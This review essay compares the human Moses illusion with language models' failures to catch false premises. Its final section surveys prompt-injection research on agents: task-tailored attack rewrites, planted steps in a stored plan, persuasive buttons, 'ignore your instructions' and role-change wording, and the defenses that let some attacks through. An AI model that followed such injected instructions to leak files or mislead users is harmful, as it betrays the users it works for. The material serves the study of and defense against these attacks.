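The evidence for this account is suggestive but not strong. The improvement in Experiment 4 was statistically significant on A′ but narrowly missed significance on d′. Kamas and colleagues estimated that they would have needed about 500 participants to confirm differences in sensitivity as small as those in the earlier experiments, so capitals and the other changes may have had small benefits that they could not detect. The hint is also hard to use outside a laboratory, because whoever writes it must already know which word is wrong and how it differs from the right one, and could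 correct the sentence instead.

### Warnings and reminders

Most experiments on the illusion already warn participants. Song and Schwarz told theirs that some questions might have no correct answer and gave the example "Why was President Gerald Ford forced to resign his office?" (Ford was never forced to resign). Most of those who then read the Moses question in ordinary print still answered "two".

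In Speckmann and Unkelbach's *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, a reminder accompanied every question. Participants chose between the ordinary answer, a wrong answer, "can't say" and "don't know". In the first experiment, 98 students chose the ordinary answer to 49% of the distorted questions. They chose "can't say" for 39% of the distorted questions and 11% of the sound ones. Because students might have confused "can't say" with "don't know", the researchers changed "can't say" to "This question can't be answered in this form" in a second experiment. The 200 online participants still chose the ordinary answer 53% of the time, and shuffling the options made no reliable difference.

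Experiments with spoken answers have often found lower miss rates, of about a third, so the multiple-choice format may even strengthen the illusion. But the questions and participants also differed, so the comparison is loose. As another possible cause, Speckmann and Unkelbach mention that people taking multiple-choice tests tend to avoid options like "none of the above". This would be a matter of criterion, since people might suspect the question and still prefer an option that looks like an answer.

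These results show that a warning does not remove the illusion, but they don't show how much it helps. Measuring that would require a group that received no warning, but people in that group who answered "two" might have noticed the error and politely ignored it. More specific advice does not seem to add much. In Experiment 3B, Kamas and colleagues told about half the participants that the capitals might help them spot distortions, and those participants did no better than the others.

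Firmer instructions may have more effect. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997) asked people to decide whether questions were accurately phrased. In Büttner's table, people missed 18% of errors when the instructions stressed accuracy and 33% when they gave accuracy and speed equal weight. A smell may also help. Lee, Kim and Schwarz (2015) found that people fell for the illusion less often when there was a fishy smell, which English speakers associate with suspicion. We can't tell from a drop in misses alone whether these people became more discerning or only more suspicious.

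Warnings have similar limits against the truth effect, people's tendency to believe a statement more when they have encountered it before. *Investigating Meaningful Consequences as an Attenuation Strategy for the Truth Effect* (Speckmann, 2022) describes an experiment in which Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017) explained the effect to participants and asked them not to rely on repetition. This warning weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

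### Hard-to-read print

Song and Schwarz reasoned that easy-to-read text feels familiar, so people trust it, and that hard-to-read print might make them more careful. They gave 32 students a question with no error in it, about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives, and then the Moses question. Some students read both questions in black Arial and others read them in a gray script font.

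The script font reduced the number who answered "two" from 15 of 17 to 8 of 15, and raised the number who correctly said "can't say" from 1 to 6. But correct answers to the question that contained no error also fell from 15 of 17 to 8 of 15. In a second experiment with 60 students, Song and Schwarz replaced the Moses question with the one about what swallowed Joshua. The number who named a fish or a whale fell from 14 of 30 to 7 of 30. Correct answers about Switzerland fell from 19 to 15, a difference that could easily be chance.

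Song and Schwarz argue that extra attention cannot explain this pattern, because attention should not make people worse at naming Switzerland. They think awkward print makes people less willing to trust the first answer that comes to mind, which helps when that answer is wrong but hurts when it is right. The usual measures don't register this as a change of criterion, though it seems like one, because nobody in either experiment called the Switzerland question distorted. People who doubted their first answer named another country or said they didn't know. A meaningful d′ can't be calculated from one undistorted question per person and no false alarms.

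One direct replication supports the basic finding. *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (Allen, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first experiment online with 52 people. Among those who knew the story, 23 of 25 answered "two" in the easy font and 18 of 26 in the difficult one. The effect was smaller than in the original and only just statistically significant (p = .04). If one fewer person in the easy-font group had answered "two", the result would have missed the usual threshold for significance.

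The broader claim that hard-to-read print makes people think harder has less support. Song and Schwarz cited early evidence that difficulty in reading improves performance on reasoning tasks. In *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues later pooled the best-known such experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it, and found no effect on how many problems people solved. A hard-to-read font might still affect how people respond to semantic illusions, but the result weakens Song and Schwarz's explanation for their finding.

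A typing error also makes a sentence harder to read, but it does not seem to help people notice a wrong name. Hsu and Kaiser (2025), in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, describe three studies in which some questions contained a second, unrelated error, such as a typo or a missing word. The second error seemed to distract people from the wrong name, and there was no clear evidence that noticing it made them read more deeply. Perhaps people looking for a mistake think they have found it once they see the typo, whereas a difficult font is not a mistake they could settle on.

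### More errors, more money, more time

In *Memory and the Moses illusion*, Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) varied how often distorted questions appeared and found that participants were better at catching distortions when they were more common, though they still overlooked many. This could easily be a change of criterion, because someone who has just found errors in several questions has good reason to suspect the next one, whether or not it is sound. Practice at finding errors could also improve sensitivity, and a higher detection rate is compatible with both.

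Paying people for correct answers has little effect. In two experiments with 613 people, Speckmann and Unkelbach paid some participants 15 or 30 cents for each correct answer and deducted the same amount for each wrong one, with no deduction for "don't know". Participants could earn up to €12 on top of a fixed €4. Higher payments reduced the illusion slightly in the first experiment and had no reliable effect in the second.

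Across the two experiments, ordinary answers to distorted questions fell from 45% without payment to 39% with the higher payment, but participants hardly got better at identifying the distortions. They said "can't say" to 44% of distorted questions without payment and 46% with the higher payment, and to 11% of sound questions in both cases. These averages give a d′ of about 1.1 either way. Instead, people facing a penalty avoided some losses by saying "don't know" more often, to both sound and distorted questions.

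Lack of effort does not seem to be the main problem, because people did not do much better when mistakes cost them money. Motivation is of limited use to people who do not know what to look for. Speckmann found that incentives also do little against the truth effect, and proposes combining them with training in strategies that work.

Time to reconsider looks more promising. In a study by Beucler and colleagues, people who answered under severe time pressure and then revised their answers caught more errors the second time, and their accuracy on sound questions also rose slightly, from 89% to 92%. However, the second look may only have restored them to their normal performance. Another group, given unlimited time and a single attempt, was about as accurate overall as those who revised.

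Expertise may also help. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, examined whether people still miss errors in their own field, and Speckmann and Unkelbach cite the study as evidence that expertise reduces the illusion. Studying a fact minutes before the test makes little difference, so experts probably benefit from more than having the right answer fresh in mind. They may know more of the features that distinguish similar names, which is the kind of knowledge that helped in Experiment 4.

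### The cost of a missed error

People who miss an error may later repeat it as true. In a further experiment, Kamas and colleagues asked questions that named the wrong person, named the right one or left the name out ("How many animals of each kind were taken on the Ark?"). Participants later answered direct questions about the same facts, such as who took the animals on the ark. They gave the wrong name 13.8% of the time if they had seen it in the earlier question, 2.7% if they had seen the right name and 3.3% if they had seen neither. For the half of the questions that fooled people most often, the rate was 21.5% among those who had seen the wrong name and about 5% in the other two conditions.

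People in the group that saw no name rarely answered "Moses", so these mistakes did not come from ignorance. Kamas and colleagues think that people already have some links in memory between Moses and the ark story, because he shares features with Noah, and that reading the distorted question strengthens those links. They expected the effect to fade with time. Bottoms and colleagues also found that people reused errors they had missed as answers to later questions, and that already knowing the right answer did not protect them.

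The table below sorts the interventions by what the evidence shows about sensitivity and the criterion.

| Effect | Intervention | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Improves sensitivity | Earlier question about a distinguishing feature | More errors caught and no more false alarms (Kamas and colleagues) |
| Mainly shifts the criterion | Looking only for errors | More errors caught, but false alarms doubled (Kamas and colleagues) |
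| Mainly shifts the criterion | Capitals in the question or in facts studied beforehand | Small gain in sensitivity at most (Kamas and colleagues) |
| Changes neither much | Money | More "don't know" answers (Speckmann and Unkelbach) |
| Cannot tell | Warnings and stress on accuracy | Illusion persists; fewer misses when accuracy comes first (Büttner) |
| Cannot tell | Hard-to-read print | Fewer misses, but worse answers to a sound question (Song and Schwarz) |
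| Cannot tell | More frequent errors | More errors caught (Bottoms and colleagues) |
| Cannot tell | A second, unrelated error | Seems to distract from the wrong word (Hsu and Kaiser) |
| Cannot tell, but promising | Time to reconsider | More errors caught and slightly better answers to sound questions (Beucler and colleagues) |

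## Do language models miss the same errors?

Recent language models usually object to a false premise presented on its own, but they do so much less often when the same premise is part of a task, which is how agents encounter almost everything they read.

### The early tests

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave 50 distorted questions to OpenAI models from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. One asked which artist designed the Sagrada Familia church in Madrid, although the church is in Barcelona. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", the researchers reset it and asked where the church is. They counted the first answer as an illusion only if the model got the location right.

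The smallest models mostly gave muddled answers or lacked the knowledge. GPT-3-davinci-003, a later and larger model, fell for 72% of the questions and objected to 18%. People fell for 64% and objected to 26%, but some of them may not have known the facts, since the researchers describe the follow-up check only for models. The next models, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, objected to 74% and 88% of the questions without writing out any reasoning first.

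Hagendorff and colleagues also told GPT-3-davinci-003 to think carefully and check each question for invalid assumptions, which raised its correct answers from 18% to 54%. But all 50 questions contained an error, so the model may only have become more likely to object to any question.

*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2023) reported a very different result for ChatGPT at about the same time. The study used 54 trivia questions from Hannon and Daneman's experiment with people. The key word in each question was correct, closely related to the correct word, or more distantly related to it. For example, a question about Snoopy could describe him as a dog, a cat or a mouse. The models had to answer the question or reply "wrong". ChatGPT flagged 13% of the close substitutes and 17% of the distant ones, and Vicuna, a smaller open model, flagged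 about 2% of each. Hannon and Daneman's participants caught between 53% and 68%.

ChatGPT did slightly better on distant substitutes, as people do, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Cai and colleagues removed the questions that earlier papers had printed as examples.

The two studies used different questions and rules for answering. Hagendorff and colleagues accepted any reply that recognized the problem, whereas Cai and colleagues asked for one specific word and put many questions to ChatGPT in the same session. ChatGPT never called a sound question wrong in their experiment, so it may have had a very high threshold for using that word. A model's illusion rate is hard to interpret without knowing the questions and the response format.

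Early models did not reliably share people's other mistakes either. In *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023) tested models from BERT to GPT-3 on three other illusions, including the sentence about trivial head injuries, and found that no model consistently made the same errors as people.

### Why Moses is a poor test

Training data drawn from a large share of the web probably includes the Moses question along with an explanation of the trick. A model trained on it can then flag "Moses" as an error without comparing him with Noah. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, note that early and smaller models often answered "two", but a newer model's success on the same question could be recall.

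Recall can also make a model fail. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and the surgeon refuses to operate, saying "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues describe models that still gave this answer to versions in which the mother had died or the surgeon was explicitly male. The familiar story prompted the usual answer, much as mentioning the ark prompts the answer "two".

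Changing a name in a famous puzzle is therefore not enough to make it new. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how different a question must be before a correct answer shows more than exposure to similar ones. Hagendorff and colleagues hired freelancers, who did not know the hypothesis, to write new questions. Other researchers assemble cases from interchangeable parts, so the exact combination is unlikely to have appeared before. However, a model may get a new question wrong simply because it does not know the relevant fact.

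### Illusion or ignorance?

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a more thorough check than one follow-up question. When a model answers a question wrongly, they ask it again with different wording, instructions and settings for how the model picks its words. If any attempt produces the right answer, they call the original mistake a semantic illusion, because the model could reach the fact. If every attempt fails, they call the mistake expressed uncertainty if the model admits at least once that it is unsure, and a confabulation if it never does.

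They applied this test to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using about ten rephrasings per question. Of the questions the models got wrong, 62% were illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding an instruction that invited the models to say "I don't know" replaced most of the confabulations with expressed uncertainty. Confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while illusions barely changed.

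The two kinds of mistake also differ in how often they were corrected. Kim and colleagues tested seven methods that use a model's uncertainty to find errors. Among the errors these methods flagged, about 30% of the illusions were corrected, compared with 4% of the confabulations.

Their "semantic illusion" is broader than the Moses kind, because they used ordinary trivia questions without a planted wrong word. They also required little evidence that a model knew the answer. On a typical illusion question, Gemma answered only 17% of 30 rephrasings correctly and Llama 13%, and a lucky guess would count as knowledge. Testing more rephrasings can change an error's label from confabulation to illusion, but never the reverse. Still, without such a check, researchers cannot tell whether a model overlooked an error or lacked the knowledge to notice it.

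### False premises in newer models

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether language models catch false premises more often when they reason, or write out intermediate steps before they answer. The test used about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. Each claim appeared in five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article that cites evidence for the claim. The researchers compared six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning on and with it off or at its lowest setting.

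Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. With reasoning, the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% when the wording was strongest. Ignorance can't explain that increase, because the claims were the same however strongly they were worded. But the strongest requests asked for an article supporting the claim, so a model that wrote one may have been following the instruction.

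With reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B did better on both true and false claims. Qwen 3 8B rejected more false claims (67%, up from 55%) but accepted fewer true ones (70%, down from 77%), so its improvement on false claims came partly from disagreeing more often, not only from getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the written reasoning included some doubt before the model supported the claim. People who miss a distortion are also less confident than people who answer the undistorted question.

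In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the task. They wrote 300 false premises and gave each to eight models, both on its own and as part of a routine request. The request included some background, a description of the desired output and an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments. The last column of the table counts only premises that the model had corrected when they stood alone.

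| Model | Corrected alone | Corrected within a task | Corrections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 10% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 15% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 14% | 83% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92% | 17% | 81% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 96% | 51% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 52% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 68% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 99% | 80% | 19% |

These models clearly had the knowledge, since they had just used it. Being good at correcting isolated claims was not enough to catch errors within a task either, as GPT-5.1 and LLaMA3.1-8B corrected isolated claims equally well but performed very differently within a task.

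Two features of the design probably inflate the losses. Telling a model to avoid extra comments in effect asks it not to correct anything. Chen and colleagues also prepared up to ten versions of the task for each premise, and the median number of tries before a model went along with the error was between one and four, so a single request would presumably produce fewer failures.

Chen and colleagues believe that the models register the error but fail to act on it. The false words were about as surprising to Qwen3.5-9B within a task as on their own. This is weak evidence that the model recognized the error, because an unusual phrase can be surprising without seeming false. *When Context Misleads* (2026) gives a similar hint from another illusion, in which a passage seems coherent although a word such as "again" lacks the earlier event it requires. Ten models exposed to Dutch showed signs of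 this illusion, yet simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could detect information about whether a text was coherent.

### The inattentional gap

People who concentrate on one task can miss something in plain view. In the best-known demonstration, viewers count the passes between basketball players, and many overlook someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, looked for a comparable effect in models by giving them the same material with a narrow instruction and with an open one. Shin counted cases in which a model reported a danger under the open instruction but omitted it under the narrow one. Cases in which the model missed the danger even under the open instruction were excluded, because the model may have been unable to recognize it.

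The main experiment used 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Shin built them by combining each of eight descriptions of a lung nodule with each of eight life-threatening findings, such as a collapsed lung that puts pressure on the heart. When asked for all clinically significant findings, four models reported the life-threatening one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the life-threatening finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, no model mentioned the life-threatening finding.

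Shin then gave 24 of these cases to three larger models. GPT-5, a reasoning model, never reported the danger when given a narrow task, but it often used up its allowance of text before answering, so only 9 comparisons were usable for the work-up and 21 for the stricter instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the danger in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96%, and its rate was still 96% when the instruction treated any mention of other findings as a failure. So a narrow task does not always stop a model from reporting a danger. Shin suggests that developers may differ in how much weight they give to following instructions and to reporting dangers when they train their models, but did not test this.

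The length of the answer seems to matter. In another experiment, asking one narrow question about the nodule cut reports of the danger from 100% to nearly zero, and the average answer shrank from 1,770 characters to 189. As Shin added more questions about the nodule, the answers grew longer and Claude Haiku 4.5 began to mention the danger again, in up to 88% of cases, but the OpenAI models did not.

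Shin ran a test closer to the gorilla experiment, placing a yellow star or a faint disc on pictures of the chest and asking models to count the ribs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, including anything unexpected, the four models reported it in 79% to 96% of cases. With this instruction, GPT-4o also reported an artificial object in 36% of pictures that had none, so some of the increase reflects a lower threshold for reporting one.

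Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original descriptions and GPT-4o mini's reports, and asked it to flag any critical finding missing from the reports. Claude caught the omission in all 24 cases where a finding was missing, and raised a false alarm in 3 of 24 cases that contained no danger.

One objection is that a model told to report only the nodule is following instructions when it omits anything else. Shin replies that viewers also miss the gorilla because of an instruction. That justifies comparing the behavior of models and people but not its causes, because viewers who miss the gorilla are unaware of it, while a model could detect a collapsed lung and leave it out as irrelevant to the request. Shin measured only what the models reported and does not claim that they share the human limit on attention. The scenarios were also few and artificial, language models judged the answers, and the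 effect was weaker in a parallel set of driving scenarios.

### From answering to obeying

The work of Chen and colleagues is most relevant to agents, because an agent always has a task. Their results suggest that a model is less likely to object while it works on a task than in a quiz or a chat. Reasoning may not remove this difference, since Sathyanathan and colleagues found modest gains from it and GPT-5 did not mention the second finding.

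In most of these tests, however, the error comes from the user. A model may reasonably let a small mistake pass to help the person who made it, and still refuse an order from a stranger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that a model can be more willing to go along with falsehoods without being more vulnerable to injected instructions. Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when a system prompt asked it to, if it judged the claim to be low-harm. Yet it was also Anthropic's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect prompt injection.

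An injection also doesn't have to contain a false statement. A request to pay an invoice contradicts nothing the model learned in training, so a knowledge check for agents would have to test whether the model can identify what the user authorized. Having the model correct a claim about whales or churches doesn't test this.

Falling for an injection also differs from missing a wrong name, as people do when they answer "two", because the agent has to carry out the injected instruction. The models in Shin's study ignored material outside their task. An agent that did the same with an unrelated demand in a web page would be safer, though it might also fail to warn the user about the demand. The same narrow focus would give less protection against a demand that looks like part of the task. Shin didn't test agents, so this is a prediction, and checking it requires injections that vary in how closely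 they fit the user's task.

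## Does fitting the user's task make an injection more likely to succeed?

Fitting the user's task probably makes an injection more likely to succeed. In most of the studies that compared them, injections tied to the user's task succeeded more often than unrelated ones. But the tied injections usually differed in other ways too. Many asked for something less alarming, and some included a reason or appeared where the agent was already looking. The experiments are therefore better evidence that task-related injections are dangerous than that their fit with the task is the reason.

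### From no successes to seven

Chang and colleagues used their nine dimensions both to classify existing attacks and to build new ones. They started with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated office, banking and travel tasks while reading material that contains planted attacks. They paired each of the 40 office tasks with one randomly chosen attack. GPT-5.6-Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, completed all 40 tasks and followed none of the attacks.

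Another model then rewrote each case so that the attack would be on-topic, change only the content of the agent's actions or answer, and take effect only under a stated condition, such as the user asking for a certain kind of help. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded.

Forty cases leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate, by the Wilson method, runs from zero to about 9% for no successes in 40 attempts, and from about 9% to 32% for seven. When each rewritten case is compared with its original, seven outcomes changed, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance only about once in 64 tries. But Chang and colleagues chose Luna partly because it had done so well on the original cases, and a model with a perfect score can only do as well or worse on the rewritten ones.

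Two older models also did worse on the rewritten versions of the same cases. The injections' success rate rose from 0% to 45% for GPT-4o mini and from 5% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B. Both models also completed fewer of the users' tasks, with utility falling from 85% to 70% and from 45% to 35%, respectively.

Chang and colleagues repeated the test on Luna with four defenses, and on another model trained to resist injections. None of the original attacks succeeded in any of these setups. The table shows the results for the rewritten attacks.

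| Setup | How it resists injections | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna alone | Its own training | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 9–32% |
| Luna with CaMeL | Plans before reading outside material and checks every tool call | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 0.4–13% |
| Luna with PromptArmor | A language model removes suspected injections | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 3–20% |
| Luna with a DeBERTa detector | A small classifier looks for injections | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 3–20% |
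| Luna with MELON | Compares the agent's behavior with the user's task shown and hidden | 8 of 40 (20%) | 10–35% |
| Meta SecAlign-70B | Fine-tuned to resist injections | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 9–32% |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. Some of the defenses differ more clearly in utility. The agent completed 90% of the users' tasks with PromptArmor, 40% with the DeBERTa detector, and 27.5% with CaMeL, which let the fewest attacks through.

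The experiment changed all three properties together, so it can't show how much the fit with the user's task contributed. Each of the other two can defeat a defense on its own. An attack triggered only by a certain kind of request may do nothing when MELON hides the user's task, so MELON has no suspicious behavior to find. An attack on content can succeed through the wording of the agent's final answer, which a check on tool calls may miss.

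Rewriting an attack can also change what the attacker wants. In one example from Chang and colleagues, the original attack tells the agent to email all the user's files to a stranger and then delete the sent message. The content-only version has the agent add a misleading contact address to its answer. An agent has far more reason to refuse to send the files, whatever its task. The rewriting model could also make small changes to the user's request, so Chang and colleagues describe the results without attributing the increase to any one property.

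An "on-topic" injection can also fit the user's task only loosely. In another example, the user wants the email addresses of the people invited to an event. The attack that sends out the user's files becomes on-topic once it asks the agent to include those addresses.

### Attacks on a stored plan

An earlier study, *Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025), varied in steps how closely the injection fit the user's task. It tested Agent-E, a web-browsing agent in which GPT-4o writes a plan and a smaller model carries it out. The attacker could edit the stored plan directly, which is much more access than someone gets by posting a web page. Because of this, and because it is reasonable for an agent to follow its own plan, the success rates may not carry over to ordinary injections.

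Some of the attacks aimed to leak private details such as the user's address. Planted steps that had nothing to do with the task never succeeded. Steps on the same subject as the task succeeded in 35.6% of runs, and steps linked to the task by an intermediate errand succeeded in 53.3%.

Patlan and colleagues wrote 15 cases for each kind of attack and report running each case five times, which would make 75 runs. However, no whole number of successes in 75 runs gives 35.6%. That figure matches 16 successes in 45 runs, so the privacy cases may have had only three runs each. Either way, there were only 15 different cases, and repeated runs of the same case tend to give similar results.

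A second set of 45 browsing tasks produced the same ordering, even though the agents' prompts now included a warning about malicious instructions. Agent-E leaked data in 20.6% of runs when the planted step shared the task's subject and in 46% when an errand linked the step to the task. Browser-use, an agent with no separate planner, leaked data in 19% of runs when the step was unrelated to the task, 31% when it shared the task's subject and 63% when an errand linked it to the task.

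The linking errand brought the attack closer to the user's task and gave the agent a reason for the next step, which probably also helped the attack. Patlan and colleagues measured how similar the texts were in meaning on a fifth of these tasks. The linked steps stood out because they were similar enough to the user's task while also matching the attacker's goal more closely. The rise from 35.6% to 53.3% may therefore come more from the added link than from greater similarity to the task.

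Whether the attack targeted a fact or an opinion mattered even more than whether it fitted the task. Attacks that pushed a false answer to a factual question succeeded in none of the runs when they were unrelated to the task and in 18.7% when they fitted it. For questions of opinion, the rates were 70.7% and 94.7%. A false claim about which country has the most people conflicts with something the model knows or can look up. The question of which technology product has been the most influential has no settled answer, and Agent-E could even be made to answer it with a pop song.

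### Claiming a connection

An attacker can also simply claim that an instruction is related to the task. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, tested this on Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of actions and reports a probability for each, rather than writing text. They combined 30 attacker goals with 17 user tasks from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark, to make 510 cases. They introduced the same malicious instruction as "additional", "related" or "directly related" material. Before the analysis, they fixed the design and set 0.02 as the smallest increase in the probability of the attacker's action that would matter in practice.

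Compared with the neutral "additional" label, "related" lowered the probability by 0.0025 and "directly related" raised it by 0.0030. The increase appeared for 25 of the 30 attacker goals but was far below the threshold. The original attacks also had little effect for a label to strengthen, since they raised the probability by only 0.043 on average and Jev chose the attacker's action in 9 of the 510 cases.

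Telling Jev to ignore its previous instructions lowered the probability of the attacker's action by 0.032 compared with the plain request, and no attack that included this wording succeeded. Rewriting the request in a natural, conversational style also lowered the probability, by 0.006, although Wu and Lim had expected it to make no difference.

Wu and Lim's result is little evidence about injections that really fit the task, because a label doesn't change what an instruction asks for. If the user wants a product review summarized and the attacker wants a door unlocked, the two requests are unrelated even if the attacker claims otherwise. Wu and Lim paired every attacker goal with every user task, so most of their attacks presumably had little to do with what the user wanted. An injection fits the task when the content of its request is related to the task, for example because both involve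 the same invoice or meeting, and the agent can recognize this without taking the attacker's word for it. The experiment is evidence against the idea that Jev simply believes an attacker who says that an instruction belongs to the task.

A more specific claim may be more persuasive. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, planted persuasive text with a button or link on copies of six popular websites, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked. For two of the user tasks, they also replaced generic phrases in the attack with ones that mentioned what the user wanted, such as the details of an event. These edits changed no more than a fifth of the text.

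Fitting the injection to the user's task raised the number of successful attacks across six models from 7 to 39 of 210 attempts on a calendar task and from 14 to 35 of 210 on a food-delivery task. The comparison isolates the effect of fit unusually well because the attacks still used the same persuasion techniques and still asked for a click. However, Korgul and colleagues chose only two tasks and warn against generalizing from them. The results also varied widely between models. On the calendar task, successful attacks against DeepSeek-R1 rose from 3 to 15 of 35, while those against GPT-5 rose from 1 to 2. GPT-5 never clicked in either version of the food-delivery task.

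The click was no more useful to the user after the rewording, so this connection was still only a claim. But the new text presented the click as a step toward what the user had asked for, while Wu and Lim's labels didn't specify what the material was related to. That may be why the rewording had a much larger effect than the labels did. The difference could also arise because a web agent and a model that chooses among three actions respond differently to the same words.

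### What the user leaves open

The fit also depends on the user's request. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack (workplace chat) tasks by how much the user left to outside material. In a fully specified request, the user gives the action and all its details, for example by asking the agent to change an address and writing out the new one. If the parameters are open, the user names the action but the agent has to look up a detail, such as the amount on a bill. If the action is open, the agent also has to find out what to do from outside material, for example when the user asks it to do everything on an online to-do list.

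The table shows the success rates of two kinds of attack. The fixed attack is a hand-written text that comes with AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack is a text that a language model revises based on how often earlier versions succeeded.

| Test | Fully specified | Parameters open | Action open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, fixed attack | 43.3% | 63.9% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, fixed attack | 36.2% | 54.6% | 83.3% |
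| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the ProtectAI filter, adaptive attack | 3.9% | 6.3% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking tasks only, adaptive attack | 13.9% | 23.2% | 66.7% |

The results for the fixed attack are the most informative because nobody had tailored it to open requests. It still succeeded about twice as often when the request left the action open as when the request was fully specified.

However, the action-open rates come from only four user tasks, which make 24 cases when paired with the attacks. Three of the four are Slack tasks, while 13 of the 17 fully specified tasks are about travel, so a difference between Slack and travel could look like an effect of openness. Banking, the only area with all three kinds of request, shows the same ordering but has just one action-open task.

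Ma and colleagues also used a second benchmark, AgentDyn. Its coding and shopping tasks followed the pattern, but its everyday-assistant tasks did not. On those tasks, GPT-4o-mini with no defense followed more than 66% of the attacks for every kind of request. Based on the logs, Ma and colleagues suggest this was because the agent made similar tool calls however much the user had specified, so it was about equally exposed to injections. If so, an open request may be dangerous partly because it leads the agent to read more outside material, even if the agent judges that material just as well.

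In *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on 30 applications from OpenAI's collection of custom GPTs with attacks on seven narrow research tasks. On Llama 3, attacks succeeded in 32% of attempts against the real applications and 12% against the research tasks. Cui and colleagues attribute the gap to the real applications' broader scope, which lets an injected task pass for a second request from the user.

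Both findings are consistent with the idea that fit helps an attack, since a broader request makes more instructions relevant. But a simpler explanation is that a user who asks an agent to do everything on a list has told it to follow the instructions there. The agent may follow a malicious one because the request gave it no way to tell which items to leave out, rather than because it mistook the instruction for something else.

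### Other explanations

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) tested 20 scenarios on GPT-4o-mini, varying which tool's output contained the injection. Rashidi notes that the study did not control for how far the attack was in meaning from the user's task. In five scenarios, the attack failed at every position, and Rashidi argues that in these the malicious action was far removed from the task. For example, the agent did not follow an instruction to secretly copy an outsider on a thank-you email to the team, but it did follow an instruction to send the data to an outside address when the user wanted a financial report summarized.

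Rashidi suggested this explanation after seeing the results, and some of the examples fit it poorly. Adding a recipient to an email the user requested would be on-topic by Chang and colleagues' definitions. In another of the five scenarios, the user wanted old drafts deleted and the attacker wanted other emails deleted, which is at least the same kind of action. Rashidi also suggests that safety training makes the model wary of destructive or high-privilege actions, which would explain the failures without distance. In two of the five scenarios, the agent called no tools when the injection was in the first tool's output, so it never read the attack. Distance may well matter, but a fair test would need people to rate it before they know which attacks succeed.

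How harmless a request looks also has a large effect on whether an injection succeeds. Cui and colleagues compared injected tasks that comply with the usage policies of language models, such as checking grammar, with tasks that violate them. On Llama 3, the compliant tasks succeeded in 48% of attempts and the violating tasks in 13%. This gap is wider than the one between real applications and research tasks. Task-adjacent injections often look harmless because they ask for more of what the agent is already doing. An experiment that compares a request to falsify an invoice total with a request to steal all the user's files therefore varies both the apparent harm and the topic.

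Differences in wording and claims of authority could also mislead a comparison between off-topic and task-adjacent injections. An off-topic injection often includes an order to drop the current task, which may reveal the attack, while a task-adjacent one has less need for such an order. Korgul and colleagues tried five manipulation techniques 756 times each. Telling the agent to ignore its instructions worked 110 times (about 15%), compared with about 30% for each of the three most successful techniques. Cui and colleagues similarly found that simple attack wording did better than elaborate wording on Llama 3 (40% versus 25%).

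But plain wording does not always work best. When Rashidi presented the same demands to GPT-4o-mini in four ways, plain requests succeeded in 5 of 20 scenarios, claims of authority in 12, and attempts to give the agent a new role in 15. With so few scenarios, the gap between plain requests and claims of authority could be chance (p = .054). If the gap is real, the same kind of forceful wording that weakened attacks on Jev strengthened them on GPT-4o-mini.

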